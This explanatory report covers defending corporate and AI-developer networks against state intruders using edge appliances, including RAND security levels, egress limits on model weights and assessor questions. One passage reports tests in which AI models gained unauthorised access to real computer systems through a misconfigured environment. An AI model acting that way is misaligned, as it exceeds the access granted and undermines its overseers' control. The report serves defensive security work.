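Blocking connections from the gateway's own address is not enough on its own, because the gateway also forwards traffic from staff laptops. An intruder who controls it can send traffic from any address in the staff range, and can therefore reach vCenter if staff addresses can. Staff should be able to reach only the applications they use, and management systems should accept connections only from a few dedicated computers.

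Administrators who work from home can connect through the VPN to one of those computers and log in to it with a hardware key. If that connection has its own encryption, an intruder on the gateway can detect it but can't read its traffic or reuse the login.

A separate device has to enforce the rules on what an appliance can reach. Carrera points out that an intruder with a stolen vCenter administrator account may be able to switch off vCenter's built-in firewall. An edge appliance has the same weakness, and the problem is worse if the appliance is also the company's only firewall. A second firewall or the switches at the centre of the network can enforce the rules. If that device and the appliance come from different makers, a single flaw is less likely to expose both.

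**The directory account.** The gateway's account should be able to look up users and nothing else. By default, Windows lets any ordinary user add up to ten computers to the company's network, and in one of SentinelOne's cases, intruders used a firewall's directory account to add two. Administrators should set that limit to zero. Restricting the account takes little effort but gives limited protection, because staff passwords also pass through the gateway and some of them belong to people with far more access.

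Blocking outgoing connections protects the gateway less than it protects systems deeper in the network. A gateway has to answer connections from the internet, so an intruder can contact a backdoor on it from outside, as UNC5221 did with BRUSHFIRE. If the company has set up its network properly, nobody on the internet can contact vCenter directly, so a backdoor on vCenter has to make an outgoing connection. That backdoor could still use the gateway as a relay, so the company also has to block connections between vCenter and the gateway.

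Logins from an appliance to a Windows computer have few innocent causes, mainly the gateway's directory lookups and scanners that check for known flaws. A small security team can therefore investigate every alarm these logins trigger. The alarms won't catch an intruder who uses an address from the range assigned to staff, so the company also needs to watch for staff accounts connecting to servers they have never used before.

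Alarms on management systems need to be immediate. In one intrusion, the group created an administrator account on vCenter, installed BRICKSTORM and deleted the account in less than 13 minutes. A weekly review of the account list would have missed it. The intruders also often switched on SSH, a remote command line that many companies disable on these systems, so an alarm for that would be useful too.

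Investigators also need to know which machine made each connection. In one case Kutscher describes, all traffic from part of a network to the cloud appeared to come from a single address, so investigators could not tell which machines were compromised. Companies should record connections before a firewall replaces the original addresses with a shared one.

A company that can't do everything at once should first restrict access to vCenter and the backup servers. This affects only a few administrators, while limiting every employee to particular applications could take months. It also protects the systems from which an intruder can copy almost everything else.

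### Whether segmentation lasts

A common objection to segmentation is that after a few years the network no longer matches the design. Administrators open a route for a project and forget to close it, or a department installs a server without telling anyone. Kutscher finds that appliances are often missing from companies' inventories, so nobody notices when the rules around them become outdated.

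Carrera gives an example of a reasonable exception that can undo the design. A backup server has to connect to vCenter on port 443 to copy virtual machines. But vCenter's standard firewall page can't limit an address to one port, so the administrator often has to trust the backup server on every port, including the ones for SSH and vCenter's own settings. Backup servers are among UNC5221's known targets, so the exception gives the group another route to vCenter. The built-in firewall also doesn't send out a record of blocked connections, so nobody would learn of failed attempts. Carrera recommends using vCenter's underlying Linux system instead to set up precise rules and logging.

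Segmentation has also contained intruders that other defences failed to stop. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* describes how Volt Typhoon exploited a year-old flaw in the firewall of an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility had gaps in its security policies, and the group went undetected for more than 300 days, but segmentation kept it out of the network that controlled the utility's equipment.

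Littleton is an easier case for segmentation than most, because office computers and industrial equipment have few reasons to connect. Segmentation is likely to weaken faster at a software company, where developers need access to many servers and their needs change every week.

Suppose a company makes two exceptions a month and one in 50 accidentally opens a route to vCenter. After three years, there is about a 77% chance that at least one such route exists. If engineers look for these routes every three months and close any they find, the chance never rises above about 11%. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection is much stronger against rules that nobody tests.

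In a simple test, an engineer connects a laptop to the gateway's part of the network and tries to reach vCenter, the backup servers and an unlisted internet address, then repeats the test with an ordinary staff VPN account. Every attempt should fail and raise an alarm within minutes. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date also helps, because forgotten routes then close automatically. An expired exception will sometimes interrupt someone's work, but they will usually report it the same day, whereas nobody complains about a route left open too long.

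## Protecting an AI developer's network

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, have model weights to protect, which few other technology firms do. Weights are the very large set of numbers that hold what a model learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and without paying for the training. The BRICKSTORM intruders already look for source code at technology companies, so an AI developer should expect similar groups to want its weights and research.

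### What an AI developer has at its edge

An AI developer's offices have much the same firewalls and VPN gateways as other companies'. But it usually trains its models elsewhere, on clusters of thousands of AI chips in data centres that often belong to someone else. Researchers connect to those clusters from the office or from home, and contractors label data and test unreleased models. Outsiders may be able to reach devices in every part of this network, and the developer controls only some of those devices.

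| Part of the edge | What a stranger may be able to reach | Who patches it | What an intruder could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | Firewalls, VPN gateways | The developer | Passwords, staff traffic, internal documents |
| Remote researchers | A VPN gateway or access broker, login servers for the clusters | The developer or the broker | The sessions of people who run experiments |
| Rented clusters | The provider's own VPN gateways and management interfaces | The provider | The machines on which models train |
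| Contractors and outside testers | Their office networks and the services they use | The contractor | Keys to unreleased models, training data |
| The public service | Load balancers and the API, the interface through which customers' programs use the model | The developer and its cloud provider | A route towards servers that hold a copy of the weights |

The rented clusters are the hardest part to check. The provider's engineers repair and reinstall servers remotely, often through the provider's own VPN gateway. Many servers also contain a small management computer that works even when the server is off. An intruder on that gateway might therefore reach the servers the developer rents without touching any device the developer owns. The developer usually can't examine the gateway or read its logs, so it depends on the contract and on what the provider tells it.

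Contractors can expose a model without any break-in at the developer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used the key to run models their jobs didn't call for, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or got into the company's core networks.

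A supplier's rules for outgoing traffic matter too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. An intruder could use the same kind of gap to send data out.

### What the public record shows

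None of the best-known intrusions and leaks at AI developers began at an edge appliance. The table includes Google and Microsoft, which have many other businesses, and some cases that involved no state.

| Made public | Company | What happened | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google | Intruders based in China stole intellectual property | A flaw in a web browser |
| 2023 | Meta | The weights of its LLaMA model appeared online | Apparently someone with access to a copy Meta had shared with researchers |
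| 2024 | Microsoft | Russian intelligence read executives' email and reached source code | A test account without a second factor |
| 2024 | OpenAI | In 2023 an intruder read staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI thought the intruder had no ties to a government | Not public |
| 2024 | OpenAI | A suspected Chinese group sent staff malicious emails | None, because OpenAI's defences blocked them |
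| 2024 | Google | An engineer copied thousands of pages on AI chips and supercomputers. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2026 | His own access as an employee |

In September 2026, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* reported that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. The researchers weren't working for a state, but a state's hackers have at least as much skill and far more time.

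The lack of a publicly known case in which an AI developer was breached through an edge appliance is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Investigators often can't establish how an intruder got in because the logs no longer exist. Most victims of the appliance campaigns also remain unnamed. Google's investigators described the BRICKSTORM victims only by type, and one of those types, "technology companies", could include an AI developer.

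There are also very few frontier developers, and they have existed for only a few years. Suppose there are five, that each has a 10% chance a year of a state intrusion through an appliance, and that one such intrusion in five becomes public. Over three years, there would be a 79% chance of at least one intrusion and a 74% chance that the public would have heard of none. These numbers are invented, but they show that a serious problem could exist without any public reports. Estimates of the risk have to come mainly from what the same intruders did to similar companies.

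### What developers have published about their defences

**Anthropic** has published the most detail of the three companies covered here. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Laptops run EDR software and can start only approved programs.

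Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these egress controls "preliminary" in 2025. According to its shorter announcement, Anthropic aims to set the limits low enough that even a thief who controlled much of its network would have great difficulty copying the weights before someone noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out where its data was going, which also helps it detect intruders, whether or not they want the weights.

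The controls on laptops generally don't work on appliances. Anthropic's six categories of attack include attacks on internet-facing servers and badly configured cloud resources, but the company doesn't say how many appliances it has or how fast it patches them. Naming the appliance models would tell attackers which exploits to buy, but Anthropic could publish its patching times without that risk.

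The 2025 protections are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and states' untargeted attacks, but not a state that targets Anthropic specifically. They also exclude "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. That exclusion matters for appliances because an intruder on a VPN gateway can take over a researcher's session and look just like that researcher. The physical key and the second approval are then the main obstacles, so there is good reason to ask for them at each request, not only at VPN login.

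OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes the company's research clusters. Research machines can connect only to listed internet addresses. More than one person has to approve access to stored weights, and private links connect that storage to the research systems to reduce its exposure to the internet. A list of permitted addresses doesn't limit how much data goes to each one. If the list includes a large cloud storage service, a thief may be able to open an account there and send stolen data to it.

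A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed six measures for the industry, including trusted computing for AI chips and stronger isolation between customers who share a data centre, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. With trusted computing, a chip can prove which software it is running before it receives the key to the weights. An intruder on the provider's gateway would then find only encrypted files. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto offline computers and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them.

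**Google** shows that a very large company can work largely without a staff VPN. After the intrusion it disclosed in 2010, it built BeyondCorp, which it has described in a series of articles since 2014. BeyondCorp works much like an access broker that Google runs for itself. Staff open internal applications through a proxy server, which checks the person and the laptop before it passes on a request. An employee in the office goes through the same checks as one at home, so an intruder gains much less from being inside the network.

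Google's BeyondCorp proxy can still be reached by strangers, so the company still has a network edge. But Google writes the proxy's software itself, so it can patch flaws without waiting for an appliance maker and can inspect the machine if it suspects a break-in. Smaller developers would have to buy a similar service and trust its provider. BeyondCorp is mainly for office applications, so it is weak evidence of how well Google protects the weights of its Gemini models.

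### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of how well AI developers protect their models use the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and US national security officials. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably stop and the measures it would need, including all those from the levels below.

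| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of the network edge | Limits on data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A firewall that inspects application traffic, and updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sensitive access only from the internal network or through a VPN, with hardware keys, and security updates on production systems within 21 days | None |
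| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Critical updates on production systems within 7 days, and security checks on every device that joins the network, including printers | For researchers who run their own code on the weights, about 1% of the weights a year in total, unless they use another approved method |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state groups | A few defined connections to the weights, all through simple, specialised hardware | A hardware limit on all connections together, about 5% of the weights a year |
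| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No outside connection to the weights, except where the model serves customers | Complete isolation, with the same exception |

The lower levels fit poorly with the record of attacks on appliances. A developer could meet level 2's VPN requirement with an exposed SSL VPN gateway, the kind Norway told businesses to replace. The firewall that level 1 requires is also a complex device that is often reachable from the internet. RAND's researchers were writing about weights in general, and a VPN is better than no protection. But an assessor who only checks that a VPN exists might give credit for a device that a state later uses to break in.

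The patching deadlines are more useful. UNC5221 first attacked Ivanti's gateways about a month after the February 2025 patch, so a developer that met the 21-day deadline would have patched in time. Meeting level 3's 7-day deadline would have protected against the first attack on roughly 71% of the known flaws in Google's 2023 sample. Neither deadline helps against a zero-day. For that, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. It asks for four layers at level 4 and eight at level 5.

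Level 4 also rules out many rented clusters. RAND's researchers suspected that standard cloud services could not meet it, since the developer's machines would need at least a separate room. A developer can therefore secure its own network and still fall short of Level 4 because of its cloud provider.

Later work uses the levels as a common scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, uses them to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Some of RAND's original researchers have since written an essay for the American think tank IFP proposing a national programme to reach level 5.

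In December 2026, many articles, including Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), repeated a Financial Times story about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, the middle of the scale. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

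Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, since outsiders can't see how a company approves access to its weights, but a weaker one to the main finding. In its own risk report that August, according to Faisal, Anthropic said its security for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It described nation-state attackers who combine new zero-days as out of scope and said no frontier developer could yet stop them. A state intruder exploiting an unknown flaw in a VPN gateway could be one of these attackers.

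### The draft standard for level 5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5 (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been working since March 2025 to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. They consulted the security heads of OpenAI and other companies, who do not necessarily endorse the draft. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

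The draft describes a network with no internet connection. It contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the models and run only approved, digitally signed software. Each enclave stays within one building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Researchers work in the wider isolated network and send requests to the enclaves.

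This removes VPN gateways and public login pages, but not every edge device. The isolated network can include several data centres and offices, and encrypted links have to join them. At each end of a link, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. PHP2Shell shows a possible weakness in this plan, because different suppliers often use the same open-source code. An organisation buying two encryptors should compare their component lists as well as their brands.

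Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even two encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. If they can't, some companies that train one model across several sites would have to move large amounts of data between them on disks, which could make such training impractical. Their draft is mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. A company that sells access to such a model has to keep at least one copy connected to customers in some way.

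### What an egress limit protects

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte per parameter. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy it, and some smaller amounts of data, at three speeds. The slowest is RAND's example for level 4, which is 5% of the weights a year. For this model, that is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

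| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| The weights at half a byte each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of that smaller copy | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |
| Research code | 100 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | 17.5 hours |
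| A one-page note on a training method | 10 KB | Under a millisecond | 8 milliseconds | 6 seconds |

The second and third rows follow advice from RAND. A thief can round each weight to 4 bits (half a byte) and still have a model that works fairly well. Many models also consist of specialised parts, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to give someone dangerous abilities. RAND therefore suggests setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size.

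A limit of 10 Mbit/s gives defenders time to notice a theft but doesn't prevent one. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, long enough to copy this model 42 times at that speed. They could also avoid a sudden jump in traffic by using only 5% of the limit. The full copy would then take 185 days and the 4-bit copy about 93. The limit is valuable only if someone investigates small, steady, unexplained flows of data.

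At RAND's level 4 speed, an intruder who stayed for 393 days would take about 5% of the full weights, or 11% of the 4-bit copy. Limiting transfers to that speed protects the weights even if nobody notices the intruder.

The output limit has to apply to all researchers combined. RAND's level 3 allows researchers to run their own code on the weights if the total output stays below about 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 GB for this model. But RAND also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher could then output 12 GB a year, already over the target, and all 50 could output 600 GB, more than the whole 4-bit copy. An intruder on a VPN gateway can collect many researchers' sessions, so a developer should assume that a thief could use all the quotas at once.

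A low limit on outbound traffic is much harder to maintain when the developer serves customers. If the public service sends out a million words a second, at six bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 48 megabits per second, enough to carry the full weights in about two days. A thief who hid stolen data in 5% of that traffic would need about 39 days. The developer can't reduce the traffic to 13 kilobits per second without closing the service, but it can put a simple device between the model and the internet that passes on only text of the expected form and length. This makes hiding data harder but not impossible.

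This may be why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both can be right, because a cluster that only trains models can have a low limit and one that serves millions of people can't. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave the enclave, so they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer.

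An intruder may control the company's firewall, so the firewall shouldn't enforce the limit. At level 4, RAND recommends a limit in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data faster than the limit. The developer also has to count every exit toward the total, including backup links, the cloud provider's management network and connections to other data centres.

Even a perfect bandwidth limit doesn't protect research code. A thief could copy 100 MB of code in 80 seconds at 10 Mbit/s, or overnight at the level 4 speed. The code may also be stored outside the limit, because researchers need it on their laptops and in their code repositories. For some thieves it is worth more than the weights, since it helps them train their next model as well as run the current one.

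Ideas are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods and design knowledge behind AI progress, and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. Some secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An intruder who reads staff messages through a compromised VPN gateway could learn such a secret without causing any unusual traffic.

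Egress limits also don't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or an intruder from damaging a model instead of stealing it. They protect only the copies behind them. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. An intruder could steal a forgotten copy from a laptop without having to get past the data centre's egress limit.

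### Where to concentrate the defence

Security specialists differ over which part of this network deserves the most effort.

Some would concentrate most of the defensive effort close to the weights. A state can also get in by phishing, bribing an employee or going through a supplier, so fully securing the VPN gateway closes only one of many routes. An intruder using almost any of these routes still has to reach the same few storage systems. Requiring a second person's approval, encrypting the weights so that only the AI chips can decrypt them, and limiting outbound data in hardware all work however the intruder got in. The public record gives this view some support, since it includes cases involving employees, shared copies and stolen accounts but none involving edge appliances.

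This approach protects only the model weights. Research code and staff messages are spread across the company, and a second person can't approve each time someone opens them. The controls near the weights also depend on other systems, such as the directory that records who may approve a request. If an intruder moves from a gateway to that directory, one person may be able to give both approvals. The approval system therefore needs its own accounts and hardware keys, so that a stolen directory password isn't enough to approve a request.

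Others would remove exposed appliances altogether. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He means that a capable group will eventually find a flaw in anything it can reach, so the owner should treat the exposure itself as the problem. AI strengthens this argument because attackers may now need less time to find a flaw or turn a patch into an exploit. Google's experience shows that staff can work without a VPN, and a young company with mostly cloud-based software has much less to migrate than an old bank.

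If a developer removed its own edge appliances, its cloud provider's would remain, and staff would still need to log in through another system, such as an access broker. A state could attack the broker, or steal a researcher's session from an infected laptop and use it through the broker. Removing the gateways should therefore reduce break-ins, but the developer can't assume that the most determined groups will give up.

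The third view is that only an isolated network can keep out the most capable states. RAND's researchers believed in 2024 that nobody could use standard products and methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Each control added to a connected network is more software, which may have its own flaws. Isolation removes the remote route, so an attacker needs an insider, a tampered device or physical access. All three are slower and riskier for a state than an exploit it can launch from home.

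Malware can still reach an isolated network. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. An isolated network also needs new software and data all the time, and every delivery could bring in something malicious. The larger drawback is that isolation hinders research, because AI researchers rely on outside code, web searches and quick experiments. Some would leave for a competitor with fewer restrictions. RAND's experts ranged from thinking level 3 could stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the top states.

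Removing exposed appliances is the easiest of the three measures to justify. It costs a developer little compared with its spending on computing, protects code as well as weights, and makes the other two measures easier. Developers should add controls close to the weights at the same time, since these also protect against insiders. Isolation is harder to judge because its value depends on who is attacking. It looks excessive for a model that competitors will match in six months. For a model that can do most of its developer's research, a leading state might well launch the kind of operation that Thiergart and colleagues describe, and no one has published another plan that they claim would stop it.

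A developer can delay deciding whether to isolate its networks, but it can't delay all the preparation. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already built suitable rooms and ordered suitable chips. Anthropic describes its egress limits as a step towards isolated networks, which it thinks may eventually be necessary.

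### Questions for an outside assessor

Outside reviewers can't judge most of these defences without access, as Anthropic's dispute with RAND shows. Reviewers who have access should ask for test results and records, because a written policy shows only what the company intended.

| Question | Answer that counts as evidence | Answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What can strangers reach, including at cloud providers and contractors? | The assessor's own scan matches the inventory, and every device has a named owner | A network diagram |
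| How long did the last ten appliance updates take? | The makers' release dates beside the installation dates in the devices' logs | A policy that promises seven days |
| What could an intruder on the VPN gateway or access broker reach? | The assessor connects from that position, every forbidden attempt fails, and each one raises an alarm | A list of firewall rules |
| How fast can data leave the systems that hold the weights? | A test with a dummy file through all exits at once, with the assessor in control of the firewall | The configured limit on one connection |
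| Where are all the copies of the weights? | A search of servers, backups and laptops finds only copies that someone approved | A statement that staff may not make copies |
| Can one person, or one stolen session, obtain the weights? | A tester with a real researcher's session and laptop fails to get them | The fact that staff use a second factor |
| How many exceptions to these rules exist? | A list with an owner and an expiry date for each, which has become shorter over the past year | "None" |
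| Could investigators trace a break-in from last year? | Staff produce the gateway's logs for a day the assessor picks, 18 months ago | A contract with a log storage company |
| What happens if the cloud provider finds an intruder on its own gateway? | A contract that sets a deadline for telling the developer, and a record of the last drill | The provider's security certificate |
| How quickly can the company disconnect its remote access? | The date and duration of the last real test, and how staff worked during it | The name of the person in charge |

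The question about exceptions may be the most revealing. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which is more believable than claiming to have none. Researchers under pressure to finish a training run will ask for shortcuts, and managers will approve some of them. An assessor should pick several exceptions at random and try to reach the model weights through each one.

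The assessor also needs to repeat the tests, because new clusters and suppliers can change a developer's network within months. A good result from last year is weak evidence that a data centre opened this spring is secure. A sensible contract would let the assessor return at short notice after any large change and require the developer to report how many of the earlier failures it has fixed.
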